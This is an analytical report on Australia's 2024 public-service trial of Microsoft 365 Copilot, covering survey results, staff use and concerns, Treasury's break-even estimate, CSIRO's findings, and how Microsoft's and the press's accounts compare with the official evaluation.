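The hour and the numbers of days are both assumptions here. For a single activity, such as writing first drafts, 35 minutes would still be too high, because people don't do the same task every time they open Copilot. But some respondents had probably already averaged their savings over the whole week, as the question asked, and for them this calculation would make the same reduction twice.

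## What did staff use Copilot for, and what reduced the benefit?

Participants used Copilot mainly to summarise meetings and documents and to reword text. About a third used it daily, but only 6 per cent used it for most of the day, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Employee-related outcomes*. Most wanted to keep it, but the time spent checking and rewriting its output offset some of the time saved.

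### The most popular features

The final survey asked people how often they used particular features. These are the shares who used each one at least a few times a month, from the DTA's data tables:

| Feature | Application | Share of respondents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | Teams | 72 |
| Suggested rewording | Word | 71 |
| General questions | Copilot's chat window | 58 |
| Drafting help | Outlook | 43 |
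| Email summaries | Outlook | 41 |
| Creating slides | PowerPoint | 33 |
| Data analysis | Excel | 20 |

Document summaries in Word were as popular as rewording. The threshold for counting someone as a user was low, at a few times a month, so someone who summarised three meetings in a month counts the same as someone who summarised every meeting. Senior executives and EL 2 staff used meeting summaries more than others, probably because they attend more meetings.

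People had the most trouble with Copilot in Excel. It could work only with data that the user had first put in a table, and even then it often replied that it couldn't complete the request. Sometimes it suggested a formula for the user to enter instead of doing the analysis. Almost a third of respondents to the midway survey said that Copilot in Excel had not met their expectations, the worst result for any application. (In Word, by contrast, Copilot couldn't read tables.) Some participants may also have had little spreadsheet work to do.

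The main obstacle in Outlook was access to the newer Copilot features. Microsoft released these first for the new version of Outlook, which many participants probably didn't have. They could use Outlook in a web browser, but focus group participants found the online applications worse than the desktop ones. Some people copied their emails into Word or Teams and asked Copilot for help there. The low opinion of Copilot in Outlook may therefore reflect the age of agencies' software more than the quality of the emails Copilot wrote.

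The model behind Copilot also changed late in the trial. The DTA's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* says that Copilot ran on a customised version of GPT-3.5 until May 2024, when Microsoft replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo, which could take in and produce more text. The midway survey closed on 17 May, so the complaints about Excel mostly concerned the older model.

### What participants thought of it

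The evaluation's best-known results on opinion come from different groups of people:

| Opinion | Share (%) | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to keep using Copilot | 86 | 827 participants |
| Copilot improved the speed of their work | 69 | Final survey respondents |
| Copilot improved the quality of their work | 61 | Final survey respondents |
| Copilot helped their team's quality and efficiency | about 65 | 209 managers |
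| Copilot let them spend time on higher-value or more complex tasks | 41 | 807 participants |

It is unclear which respondents the speed and quality figures cover. According to a caption in the full report, they cover the 330 people who answered both the first and last surveys, but another table shows higher figures, 74 and 63 per cent, for those same people. The lower figures probably cover everyone who answered the final survey.

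These figures also include people who only "somewhat" agreed. In the full breakdown linked from the DTA's *Summary of evaluation findings*, 43 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that Copilot had made them faster, and 35 per cent that it had improved their work. The questions about keeping Copilot and about higher-value tasks had no "somewhat agree" option, so readers can't conclude much from the gap between 86 and 69 per cent.

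Most people did not report moving time to better work. The share who did was 41 per cent, which the DTA rounded to 40 in its summary. Those who did described spending less time as a "corporate archaeologist", searching for old documents, and more time building relationships with the people they serve. The survey did not measure how many hours they had moved.

Fewer than 3 per cent of the managers thought Copilot had harmed their team's work. Managers said that staff produced briefing material faster and wrote more consistently. But only about 36 per cent of managers in the midway survey were confident that they could tell which work was produced with Copilot. A manager can notice that briefs are arriving sooner, but will find it harder to judge whether Copilot improved a particular brief.

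Staff had high expectations of Copilot, which the DTA attributed partly to how companies marketed generative AI. Among the 330 people who answered both surveys, 84 per cent expected Copilot to reduce the mental effort of tedious tasks, and 73 per cent later said it had. Only 25 per cent expected it to let them attend fewer meetings, and 12 per cent found that it did. Their overall view barely changed, with 78 per cent expecting Copilot to be a net positive for their work and 76 per cent still thinking so at the end.

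### Valuing a tool without using it every day

Someone can use Copilot only occasionally and still want to keep it. Suppose an officer dislikes taking the minutes of a long weekly committee meeting. If Copilot writes a decent first draft, she will use it once a week and be sorry to lose it. An estimate of time saved may not capture how much she values being spared a dull job.

Keeping the tool also cost participants nothing, since their agencies paid for the licences, and the survey question didn't mention a price. Even a person who found Copilot only slightly useful therefore had good reason to agree. Some had reasons unrelated to their own workload. Participants regarded Copilot as safer than other AI tools, and senior executives welcomed the trial as a sign that the public service was taking up new technology. The 86 per cent result strongly suggests that people liked having Copilot, but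 it is weak evidence that the tool was worth the price of a licence.

Several obstacles also kept use moderate. Focus group participants often forgot that Copilot was there because the buttons were easy to miss, and some forgot to record meetings they wanted summarised. Among those who used it only a few times a month, some had given up after a poor first experience or because checking the output took longer than doing the work themselves. Others lacked confidence and couldn't find time for training. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that use was also light in a later British trial, where users averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day.

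### Checking and rewriting the output

Most focus group participants found errors in Copilot's output, typically statements that were believable but wrong. A language model generates likely text with no built-in check on whether it is true, and its inventions are known as hallucinations. It can also give different answers to the same request, so one good result did not guarantee another. Many participants therefore checked the output for mistakes, and some read every document in full. To be sure that a summary has left out nothing important, a person has to read the original, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

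Copilot's drafts needed work on style as well as accuracy. Many participants said that it couldn't reproduce the standard style of Australian Government documents, and some had to rewrite its drafts heavily to reach the tone that senior readers expected. Follow-up requests could bring a draft closer to what was needed, but people didn't always think this worth the effort. Some avoided Copilot altogether for important documents, which would have limited the time savings to more routine writing.

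Copilot's search often retrieved outdated or irrelevant files when staff asked for information through the chat in Teams. It couldn't give priority to documents from the user's own team, and it listed at most three sources, without showing why it had chosen them. A well-written brief could therefore contain last year's rules. An agency might prevent more of these mistakes by archiving old files than by teaching staff to write better prompts.

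For a small minority, the extra work took more time than Copilot saved. Seven per cent lost time on slides, the highest share for any of the nine tasks. The DTA did not publish the share who lost time on at least one task, which could be larger because different people may have had trouble with different tasks.

In a survey by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources midway through the trial, 60 per cent of participants said they had to make moderate to significant edits to Copilot's output. People also edit first drafts by colleagues they trust, so this doesn't necessarily show distrust, as the DTA took it to. It would be more useful to compare this with how much editing a human first draft needs, but the evaluation has no figure for that. In the same survey, 96 per cent wanted to continue using Copilot, so needing to edit the output evidently didn't stop people from finding it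 useful.

### Training and confidence

Writing a good prompt was new to many staff. A chief information officer told a focus group that "people did not know how to do that". Participants found that specifying the style, tone or format they wanted greatly improved the results, and that vague requests tended to produce generic answers.

The official summary gives 75 per cent as the share of people with three or more forms of training who were confident, but the figures in the full report imply about 65 per cent. In the full report, almost half of all respondents were fairly or very confident, and the share was 16 points higher among people with three or more forms of training. The 75 may be a mistake. Either way, people with more forms of training were clearly more confident.

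But the survey's definition of training makes it hard to say why. The DTA's questionnaire asked how people had learned to use Copilot, and the options included experimenting with it, finding resources on the internet, and attending sessions run by their agency or Microsoft. An enthusiast who had tried out the features, read some articles and attended one session would count as having three forms of training, while a colleague who had spent two days in an excellent course would count as having one. The measure therefore reflects curiosity and spare time as well as teaching.

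Confidence could also have come first, since people at ease with software are more likely to experiment with it. Agencies that offered several kinds of training may also have had better technical support, or managers who encouraged staff to use Copilot. A randomised trial of extra training could have separated these causes. It would also have needed to test participants' skills, because the survey measured only how confident people felt, and confident users may check Copilot's output less.

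Training may still have helped, and 76 per cent of those who attended sessions run by their agency or Microsoft found them useful. Focus group participants complained that Microsoft's sessions concentrated on features instead of uses, and that some of its trainers didn't understand the public service. Several said they learned most from informal events within their agencies, such as lunchtime talks and "promptathons", where colleagues shared examples from their own work.

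### File permissions, records and recording

Copilot gave some participants sensitive information that they should not have been able to open, largely because their agencies had not classified or stored it properly. One agency representative called this a governance problem, "not a Copilot issue".

Some agencies mark sensitive documents with Janusseal, a third-party classification program that didn't work with Copilot. People the DTA interviewed thought this could give staff access to information they weren't cleared to see. Microsoft replied that the fault concerned labelling, not security, and that Copilot had a built-in safeguard.

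Some agencies banned staff from entering sensitive information into Copilot, while others allowed it. *Survey Insights on M365 Copilot Adoption* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants at CSIRO, the national science agency, had more pronounced concerns about data privacy by the end of the trial. In interviews for *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (2025), CSIRO staff expressed more trust in the agency's own governance and IT department than in Microsoft.

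Meeting summaries, the most popular feature, raised legal questions because they depend on a transcript. Australians can request government documents under freedom of information law, and participants didn't know whether that law covered transcripts and other text Copilot generated. Two people in the focus groups feared that staff would speak less openly if it did. Two also worried that a transcript might attribute a remark to the wrong person. The state of Victoria had already stated that, for its own agencies, records created with AI are public records.

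Recording also raised concerns about consent. Three focus group participants worried that staff would feel pressured to accept recording once it became normal, and two more asked whether colleagues would come to expect a transcript of every informal chat. These are small numbers, but some agencies took the problem seriously enough to forbid transcription. Those bans protected staff who didn't want to be recorded but deprived their colleagues of the feature that participants used most.

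Staff were also unsure whether they needed consent from a member of the public before using that person's details to draft a reply, and whether they should disclose that Copilot had helped write it. Five focus group participants favoured disclosure. Others feared that a disclaimer would make staff careless, since they could blame any errors on the AI. Everyone agreed that the user is ultimately accountable, but it was less clear who should be responsible for a published document if one person had misfiled the sensitive data in it, another had drafted it with Copilot and a third had approved it.

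### Jobs, skills, bias and lock-in

Participants also worried about effects that a six-month trial was too short to show. The DTA's *Unintended outcomes* records many of these concerns, several of which came from only one or two people. These are better read as things to watch for than as findings about Copilot's effects.

Copilot seemed to do well at taking notes and preparing minutes, which raised the worry that agencies might need fewer administrative staff. Women hold 75 per cent of administrative and clerical jobs in Australia, and agency representatives pointed out that entry-level administration is a common way into the public service for women and for people from marginalised groups. Losing those jobs could therefore also prevent careers that would have started there. The evaluation did not find that any agency had cut staff because of Copilot. Whether agencies do so depends on how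 they use the time saved, and the hope that staff will move on to higher-value work is little reassurance to people whose jobs are entirely routine.

The NDIA, which runs Australia's disability insurance scheme, limited its trial to a small proof of concept for the first four months. The difficulties it listed included concerns about data security and a perception among staff that the real purpose was to reduce their numbers.

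Two focus group participants feared that relying on Copilot would weaken people's writing, their ability to build an argument and their knowledge of their subject. Two others thought some loss of skill was acceptable because judging a draft would matter more than producing one. But people may learn to judge drafts partly by writing them. An experienced officer can spot a weak argument in Copilot's output because she has written hundreds of briefs, but a graduate who starts with Copilot may not get that practice.

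One participant thought that Copilot favoured western thinking and ignored other frameworks. Others found that it handled First Nations words poorly and misspelt the names of people or places. The evaluators did not test how often this happened. But even an occasional misspelling could cause offence when an agency writes to an Aboriginal community, and a reviewer who doesn't know the correct spelling won't catch it.

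Two focus group participants raised vendor lock-in, where dependence on one supplier makes switching too costly or difficult. They thought agencies might stay with Copilot even if better products appeared, just because it fitted their existing Microsoft licences. Information Age's *Govt flags challenges of Microsoft Copilot AI trial* reports that the DTA's chief executive, Chris Fechner, told a Senate committee in August 2024 that the deal would not lock in the public service. A DTA spokesperson added that Copilot's benefits were "limited to specific features and use cases". That doesn't really address the participants' concern, which was about convenience rather than Copilot's quality. Of the 16 per cent of respondents who also used other AI tools for work, 44 per cent said those tools met their needs better, while 24 per cent preferred Copilot. These respondents may have tried other tools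 because Copilot disappointed them, but the result does suggest that better options existed for some jobs.

### Disabled and neurodivergent staff

The official summary suggests that generative AI could make workplaces more inclusive, particularly for neurodivergent staff, people with disability and people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds. The full report has only anecdotes to support this. Participants liked using Copilot to simplify technical material, translate documents and check their tone.

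More detailed evidence comes from the NDIA, which the trial's organisers had invited to test accessibility. The agency included members of its Employee Disability Network, and its draft report of June 2024, later released under freedom of information law, describes their feedback as "overwhelmingly positive". Neurodivergent users said Copilot helped them manage tasks and stay focused. Blind and visually impaired users could participate more fully in meetings because they could rely on a recap afterwards. The draft still contains editing notes. It summarises what users said without measuring their work, so it can't show how common or large the benefits were. The Department of the Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* also mentions improvements in accessibility and inclusion.

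The NDIA reported that Copilot worked well with JAWS, a screen reader that reads text aloud or sends it to a braille display, but problems with JAWS made up 16 per cent of all the issues in the DTA's register. Both could be true if Copilot worked with JAWS in some applications but not others, or if meeting recaps were useful enough to make up for awkward menus.

The draft describes Copilot in Teams as the biggest "gamechanger" for staff with hearing impairments, because it provides live transcripts and recaps. A ban on transcription that reassures one officer could therefore make the meeting harder to follow for a colleague with a hearing impairment.

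## Does Microsoft's account match the evaluation?

Microsoft's numbers mostly match the evaluation's, but its conclusions go further than the evidence. Puthucode took nearly all his figures for the trial from the evaluation or the government's announcement, and he acknowledged that many participants used Copilot very little. But he treated participants' impressions of the tool as proof of what it had achieved, and he left out the main reasons for caution.

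The table compares his main statements with the findings published by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA).

| What Microsoft wrote | What the evaluation found | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot "delivers significant productivity gains" | Participants believed they worked faster and better | Overstated |
| The evaluation was "independent" | The DTA and Nous carried it out together | Only in part |
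| 86% of participants wanted to keep Copilot | 86% of 827 survey respondents did | Right figure, smaller group |
| 77% were optimistic about it | 77% of the 330 people who answered both the first and last surveys were | Right figure, smaller group |
| The evaluation "measured three key activities" | Participants estimated savings on nine | No |
| People saved up to an hour a day over the three activities | Averages of 0.8 to 1.0 hours for each activity, with no total | One possible reading |
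| 40% used the time for higher-value work | 41% of 807 respondents said Copilot had enabled this | Nearly |
| Only a third used Copilot daily | 32% did | Yes |
| Some participants saw "perceived risks" to data security | Some staff were able to open documents they shouldn't have seen | Understated |
| Copilot can make workplaces more inclusive | It might, according to a few participants | Overstated |

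### Productivity and hours saved

The claim of "significant productivity gains" has the weakest support. In its summary, the DTA described the improvements as "perceived", or as something participants "believed". "Significant" could suggest that the gains had passed a statistical test, but the DTA's *Methodological limitations* shows that the evaluators ran such tests only on the three repeated questions, none of which was about hours saved. Puthucode probably meant that the gains were large, but the evaluators couldn't establish that either, because they didn't measure the work.

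The DTA doesn't seem to have taken participants' estimates of the time they saved entirely literally. Its summary calls Copilot's effect on communication "negligible", although participants estimated that it saved them about half an hour a day on digital communication, which would add up to more than 100 hours a year.

Puthucode is wrong that the evaluation "measured three key activities", because the survey asked for estimates and covered nine activities. He was probably following the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), whose executive summary highlights the same three. The selection is odd because participants reported saving more time on meeting minutes than on searching for information, though the DTA may have regarded minutes as a kind of summary. The selection also leaves out some weaker results. The DTA reports that fewer than half of respondents said they saved at least half an hour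 a day on slides, data analysis, code or digital communication.

Puthucode interpreted the time savings cautiously at first. The averages for the three activities add up to almost 2.8 hours a day, but he claimed only "up to an hour" for all of them together. Later in the post, he dropped the "up to" and called the one-hour saving "compelling".

### Whether the evaluation was independent

Puthucode described the work as an "independent evaluation, completed by Nous Group" for the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). Nous wrote the final report, but the DTA described the evaluation as "jointly delivered by the DTA and Nous". The DTA had also run the trial, so it was helping to assess its own project.

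The DTA wrote in one appendix that it had engaged Nous "to conduct" the evaluation, but in the executive summary that it had engaged the firm "to assist". Microsoft could reasonably have relied on the appendix, but "independent of Microsoft" would have been more accurate.

### Security, accessibility and policy work

Puthucode wrote that some participants were cautious about "perceived risks to data security", but the Digital Transformation Agency also recorded cases in which Copilot gave staff access to sensitive documents. Agencies' poor control of their own files largely caused these cases, so they don't show that Copilot's security had failed. Still, Puthucode described the problem as a perception even though it had occurred. Puthucode also presented productivity gains as fact, although these gains were perceived.

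His reference to JAWS, a screen reader, is also easy to misread. He listed better compatibility with JAWS among Microsoft's improvements and called it "an important integration called out in the report". The DTA had cited the integration as a source of problems, though it added that such integrations were outside the trial's scope.

Puthucode also suggested that Copilot could help with policy recommendations and speed up Cabinet submissions. This has some basis, since a few participants had used it to draft material for Cabinet submissions. But participants in policy jobs told the evaluators that only people should develop policy advice, and some feared that using AI would damage public trust. One called it "a conflict and an ethics issue" for AI to create government policy positions. Better software wouldn't resolve this objection, and Puthucode did not mention it.

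### What Microsoft disclosed and left out

Microsoft deserves credit for several disclosures. Puthucode repeated the Digital Transformation Agency's description of use as "moderate", mentioned fears about jobs, writing skills, security and the environment, and linked to the full report so readers could check his account. Microsoft was more open about how often participants used Copilot than the agency, whose announcement on the same day did not mention it.

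But he left out several things that readers needed to know to judge the results:

- **Self-assessment.** Puthucode wrote that participants "reported" saving time, but he didn't explain that the evaluation's productivity results depended on people's own judgement.
- **Volunteers.** The DTA thought participants were probably more favourable towards Copilot than the rest of the public service.
- **The upper bound.** The DTA warned that the estimated hours were probably the most Copilot could save.
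- **Checking.** Participants lost some of the time they had saved to verifying and editing Copilot's output.
- **Vendor lock-in.** Some participants feared that the government would become too dependent on Microsoft.

A company post can't cover every limitation, and the DTA left the upper-bound warning out of its executive summary. Puthucode had less excuse for not mentioning checking, because the DTA discusses it in that summary, directly under the productivity results that Puthucode used.

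The DTA's summary mentions lock-in and the environment in the same sentence, but Puthucode mentioned only the environment. The number of people who raised each concern doesn't explain the omission, since the DTA reports that two focus group participants raised lock-in and only one raised the carbon footprint. Puthucode may have been short of space, but lock-in was the concern that bore most directly on Microsoft's business.

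He didn't mention the price of Copilot either, so readers couldn't compare the benefit with the cost. Information Age reported that the trial cost more than A$1.2 million.

### Would training and updates increase the savings?

Puthucode responded to the modest results by arguing that training would increase both use and time savings, and that Copilot had already improved through more than 60 updates. Both arguments are plausible, but the trial didn't test either of them.

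He wrote that time savings "will continue to improve", which implies that they were already rising. Nobody knows whether they were, because the evaluators asked about hours saved only in the last survey. In its announcement, the DTA similarly predicted that use and sentiment would rise as staff gained experience, and it supported this with the same figures on training and confidence.

The evaluators could have begun to test the training argument by comparing the time saved by people with more and less training, since the final questionnaire asked people how they had learned to use Copilot and how many hours it saved them. The DTA published the hours by job type and grade, but not by training. Even if people with more training had reported larger savings, that might only have shown that enthusiasts sought out more training.

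A randomised trial of extra training would give a clearer answer if it timed similar work a few months later, checked the quality of that work and counted the hours spent in training. For example, an officer who saves five more minutes a day after a 3.75-hour course needs 45 working days to recover the time.

Participants complained that Microsoft's own training sessions focused too much on features. Puthucode didn't mention this, but he recommended training people in prompts for their particular roles, which would address much of the complaint.

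The number of updates is weak evidence of improvement, because an update can be major or trivial, and some didn't reach all participants. Puthucode's best example was a set of new Excel features released after the trial. Excel had been the most disappointing application, but only 20 per cent of respondents had used Copilot for data analysis in it at least a few times a month. Better features there would raise the overall saving much only if more people started using them.

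The new language model, perhaps the most important update, came in May 2024, before the trial ended. Participants had used it for several weeks when they estimated their savings in July, so their estimates may already include some of its benefit.

An agency could test the effect of updates by giving similar groups of staff the old and new versions, setting them the same tasks, and comparing their times and errors. Updates were installed unevenly during the trial, which could have allowed a rougher comparison. Results from separate trials can't replace this. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions later reported an average saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, much less than an hour. Its staff and its way of estimating the saving were different, so the lower figure doesn't mean that updates made Copilot worse.

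According to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*, the DTA planned no further whole-of-government trials of generative AI and left agencies to run their own.

### How the DTA and the press described the results

The DTA's announcement went further than Microsoft's post in some respects. Lucy Poole, a general manager at the agency, said that participants "saved an average of an hour of work a day" on note-taking and administrative duties. Puthucode had been more cautious, writing "up to" and "reported". Poole also said that staff spent 40 per cent of the saved time on activities such as mentoring and team building, but the 40 per cent was a share of the people surveyed, not of the time they saved.

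The announcement also described a "marked improvement" in speed for 69 per cent of participants, although that figure included people who only somewhat agreed that Copilot had made them faster. But unlike Microsoft, the DTA acknowledged the extra time needed to review Copilot's output.

News outlets chose very different headlines. Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (2024) repeated Poole's average, and InnovationAus also put the hour in its headline. The Decoder used "mixed results", while IDM's *APS Copilot Trial Highlights Information Governance Shortcomings* focused on how agencies managed their files. The evaluation supported all of these except the hour-a-day average, which came from the DTA's announcement.

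iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* was among the most critical. It warned readers that the evaluation relied on self-assessment and that executives were over-represented, which made it more useful than either official announcement for judging the hour a day. But its account of unmet expectations was probably too gloomy. It repeated the DTA's figure of a 54 per cent fall in the belief that Copilot would let people attend fewer meetings. That was a fall from 25 per cent of respondents to 12 per cent, so most people had never expected this benefit. Their overall opinion of Copilot had hardly changed.

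Some coverage also overstated the effect of training. iTnews reported that people with more training used Copilot more, but the DTA had linked training to confidence, not use. GovTech Review's *DTA releases report into whole-of-government trial of GenAI* (2024) reported that users were mostly "underwhelmed" at first and became more positive after more training. But 73 per cent of respondents to the first survey were optimistic, and the evaluators did not compare people's opinions before and after training.

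## What did Treasury and other Australian agencies find?

Treasury found that Copilot helped its staff with basic administrative tasks, though much less than they had expected. It found no clear evidence that their finished work improved. It estimated that a licence would pay for itself if a mid-level officer gained 13 minutes a week. CSIRO had similarly mixed results. Neither agency published a comparison of how long work took with and without Copilot.

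### How Treasury ran its trial

The Department of the Treasury gave Copilot to 218 staff for 14 weeks, from 20 May to 23 August 2024. It waited until the week after the federal Budget to avoid interrupting urgent work. Its trial therefore overlapped with the whole-of-government trial for only about six weeks, and the main evaluation would have missed most of it. Treasury's Australian Centre for Evaluation (ACE) ran a separate evaluation and published it in February 2025. ACE specialises in evaluations, but it was assessing its own department's project.

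Staff applied to take part, and had to attend an information session, check the permissions on their shared files and score at least 80 per cent on a test. Most were fairly senior. Of those who answered the first survey, 86 per cent were at APS 5 or above.

ACE surveyed participants before and after the trial, sent them five short surveys in between, held four focus groups and collected examples of how people had used Copilot. It also surveyed their managers, and 49 of 124 replied. The pre-trial survey had 153 responses. The post-trial survey had 136 according to the report's main text and 164 according to an appendix. ACE could match 100 people across these two surveys, and most of its before-and-after results come from them.

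The trial had no comparison group, and ACE thought the matched sample was too small for statistical tests. It also suspected that people who disliked Copilot had stopped answering its surveys, which would make the results look better than they should.

### What staff expected and what they got

ACE's report and press accounts of its charts, by iTnews and in TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government*, give these results for the 100 people who answered both surveys:

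| Opinion | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot reduces time spent on low-value tasks | 92 | 61 |
| Copilot speeds up my work | 85 | 49 |
| "Little to none" of my workload benefits | 6 | 59 |
| Negative about using Copilot at Treasury | 0 | 21 |
| At least fairly competent with Copilot | 30 | 48 |

The workload result looks the worst, but the questionnaire defined "little to none" as anything up to a quarter of a person's weekly work, so an officer whom Copilot helped with a full day's work every week would have been in that group. TechFinitive interpreted the result as showing that 59 per cent of staff had little or no use for Copilot. ACE also changed the question between the surveys, asking first how much of the workload "automation" could improve and later how much Copilot had improved. Part of the fall may therefore reflect the difference between automation in general and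 Copilot.

Treasury staff don't seem to have been more disappointed with Copilot than other public servants. The better-known figure of 69 per cent for speed across government includes people who chose "somewhat agree", an option Treasury's survey didn't have. Treasury's 49 per cent is best compared with the 43 per cent across government who agreed or strongly agreed. The results for quality are also close, at 39 per cent in Treasury and 35 per cent across government.

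Treasury staff used Copilot less than ACE expected. About 78 per cent used it two to three times a week or less, including 2 per cent who never used it, while 10 per cent used it more than once a day. Some gave up after early mistakes. Others found that Copilot couldn't work across several applications at once or handle PDFs, and some compared it unfavourably with ChatGPT, which they used at home. ACE attributed part of the problem to Treasury's security settings, which restricted Copilot's access to the internet.

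The trial may also have been too short. A Microsoft representative told Treasury's project team that people can take up to 12 weeks to learn to use Copilot well, which is nearly the whole trial. But if lack of practice had been the main obstacle, use should have risen over time. Instead, the share of respondents using Copilot less than once a week or never rose from 24 per cent in the second short survey to 40 per cent in the last. This is only weak evidence that practice wasn't enough, because different people answered each time and often fewer than a third of participants replied.

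### Where Treasury staff saw benefits

The clearest benefits were in routine work. After the trial, 59 per cent of respondents reported at least a moderate improvement in summarising information, 55 per cent in preparing minutes, 46 per cent in writing first drafts and 45 per cent in searching for information.

Participants sent ACE some impressive examples. One officer had to assess quotes from three suppliers against a set of criteria, which usually took six to seven hours. With Copilot it took less than one hour, including checking the results. But the officer estimated these times, and people who submit examples tend to choose their successes. A speechwriter who used Copilot to summarise policy documents reported no time savings, because checking the summaries still meant reading each document. The benefit was a second opinion on which points mattered most.

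The evidence that Copilot improved finished work was weaker. Of the respondents, 57 per cent thought it had improved their outputs, but 41 per cent saw no effect. ACE suggested that improvements were hard to trace because other people usually revise a document before it is final.

Managers noticed even less. Of the 49 who replied, 80 per cent saw no effect on the timeliness of their teams' work, 65 per cent saw none on its quality and 59 per cent saw none on its efficiency. In the whole-of-government survey, by contrast, about 65 per cent of managers thought Copilot had helped their teams. One possible reason is that those managers were trial participants themselves, whereas Treasury surveyed participants' managers whether or not they used Copilot. Treasury's managers also had to give an average for all the participants they supervised, so they could easily have missed a large benefit to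 one person.

The share of the matched group who were satisfied with their jobs rose from 69 to 83 per cent during the trial. ACE rightly declined to attribute this rise to Copilot. The first survey opened the week after the Budget, and many people in Treasury may have been less tired by August.

### The 13-minute break-even estimate

ACE estimated that an APS 6 officer would need to move about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value tasks to offset the cost of a licence. That is roughly 10 hours over a 46-week working year. ACE didn't publish the salary or licence price behind the estimate, but readers can work out an approximate price from the 13 minutes and an APS 6 salary.

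iTnews gave the base salary of an APS 6 officer at Treasury as A$94,300 to A$114,243. In a week of 37.5 hours, or 2,250 minutes, 13 minutes is about 0.6 per cent of the officer's paid time. A licence that costs the same as that time would therefore cost about 0.6 per cent of the salary:

13 ÷ 2,250 × A$94,300 ≈ A$545 a year

13 ÷ 2,250 × A$114,243 ≈ A$660 a year

The licence price behind the estimate was therefore probably around A$600 a year, or A$50 a month. It would be higher if ACE added superannuation and other employment costs to the base salary. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) had tried to keep this price confidential, but anyone can roughly calculate it from ACE's estimate and a pay scale.

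The calculation also works in the other direction:

minutes needed per week = licence price ÷ annual salary × 2,250

To cover the cost of a A$600 annual Copilot licence, someone earning A$75,000 would need to save 18 minutes a week, while someone earning A$150,000 would need to save nine. Senior staff can cover the cost with smaller time savings because they are paid more, but in the whole-of-government survey they also reported saving less time on first drafts than junior staff did. An agency therefore shouldn't allocate licences by salary alone.

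ACE didn't measure whether anyone gained the 13 minutes a week, though it thought the benefits were likely to cover the cost of the licences. That seems reasonable, because the threshold is so low. The whole-of-government trial's figure of an hour a day is about 23 times as much, and even a tenth of that, half an hour a week, would more than cover a licence. The officer who saved about six hours on supplier quotes saved enough time to cover a licence for about 28 weeks.

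The average hides a lot of variation, however. If the only staff who gained anything were the 61 per cent who reported spending less time on low-value tasks, each of them would need to gain about 21 minutes a week to cover the cost of everybody's licences. Someone who used Copilot once a fortnight would need to gain 26 minutes each time to cover the cost of their own. ACE therefore recommended giving licences first to staff who could show a likely benefit, then gradually to others.

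### What the estimate leaves out

The 13-minute estimate covers only the cost of the licence. ACE acknowledged that Treasury would also have to pay to set up and train new users, but left those costs out. If an officer spent 10 hours in the first year on training, experimenting with prompts and checking file permissions, that would add another 13 minutes a week, doubling the break-even point for that year to 26 minutes.

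Treasury also needed people to run the trial. It gave 40 early licences to IT staff, the project team and an AI working group, who handled installation, policy and evaluation. An agency that adopts Copilot permanently would have less of this work to do, but someone would still have to manage permissions, answer questions and deal with faulty updates.

The 13 minutes also has to be what is left after subtracting any extra time that the officer and her supervisor, whose time costs more, spend checking Copilot's output.

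An hour of an officer's time costs the department more than base pay, because the department also pays for superannuation and office space. If ACE counted only base pay, the officer would actually need to save slightly less than 13 minutes to cover the cost of the licence.

### Why redirected time is not money saved

Treasury still pays the same salary to an officer who gains 13 minutes, and it also pays about A$600 for her licence. In return, it gets 10 hours a year of her time for more useful work, and the value of those hours depends on what she does with them. ACE values them at her full rate of pay. If half of them went on work that nobody needed, she would have to gain 26 minutes to justify the licence.

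Thirteen minutes a week from each of the 218 participants adds up to about 47 hours, or one and a quarter full-time jobs. But Treasury couldn't cut a job as a result, because the time would be spread across 218 people in different teams. To save money, an agency would have to use the time to avoid hiring someone, reduce overtime or pay for fewer contractors. ACE reported no savings of this kind.

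At about A$600 each, licences for all 198,529 people in the APS would cost roughly A$120 million a year, though the government could presumably negotiate a discount. Agencies would see the cost in their budgets straight away, but the benefit would be small amounts of time saved across the service.

### The cost of the whole-of-government trial

Information Age reported that the whole-of-government trial cost more than A$1.2 million. That is about A$154 per licence if there were 7,769 licences, or A$208 if there were 5,765. Six months at the price implied by Treasury's estimate would cost A$270 to A$330 per licence. The reported cost may be lower because some agencies had Copilot for only three months, because the government paid a lower price during the trial, or because the figure leaves out some costs.

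It probably doesn't include participants' time, which could easily have cost more than the software. If 5,765 people each spent an assumed five hours on training, surveys and experiments, their time would have been worth about A$1.5 million at the middle of the APS 6 pay range. Many participants were more senior than APS 6, so their time would have cost more.

### What CSIRO found

CSIRO gave 300 licences to staff who had expressed interest, selecting people from a range of jobs, from researchers to lawyers and finance managers. Bano and colleagues surveyed them before and after the six-month trial. They received 244 responses to the first survey and 171 or 177 to the second (their paper gives both numbers).

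As at Treasury, the results fell short of expectations. Before the trial, 86 per cent of respondents expected Copilot to save them time. Afterwards, 37 per cent agreed that it had and another 37 per cent somewhat agreed. While 78 per cent had expected it to improve their productivity, only 21 per cent later agreed that it had, and 37 per cent somewhat agreed. Fewer respondents reported productivity gains than time savings, perhaps because they recognised that saving 20 minutes on emails doesn't necessarily produce more research.

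The responses also suggest that Copilot helped scientists more with office work than with science. Sixty-four per cent of respondents reported a positive effect on their ability to write good emails and documents, and 60 per cent on the time they spent on administration. Only 33 per cent saw a benefit for innovation and creativity, and 32 per cent for staying up to date. (Bano and colleagues accidentally reverse two of these results in their summary, listing staying up to date as a strength and writing emails as an area for improvement.)

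The paper's statistical tests only compare some opinions with others. For example, people who thought Copilot was productive were more likely to recommend it, which is unsurprising. On average, respondents rated their likelihood of recommending Copilot at 7.1 out of 10.

CSIRO also interviewed 27 of the participants for about an hour each. Only six said Copilot had met their expectations, according to *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot*. Several praised its meeting summaries, and some used it to find faults in computer code. Others noticed no change in their productivity, and a few thought it had fallen. One blamed the fall on taking part in the trial.

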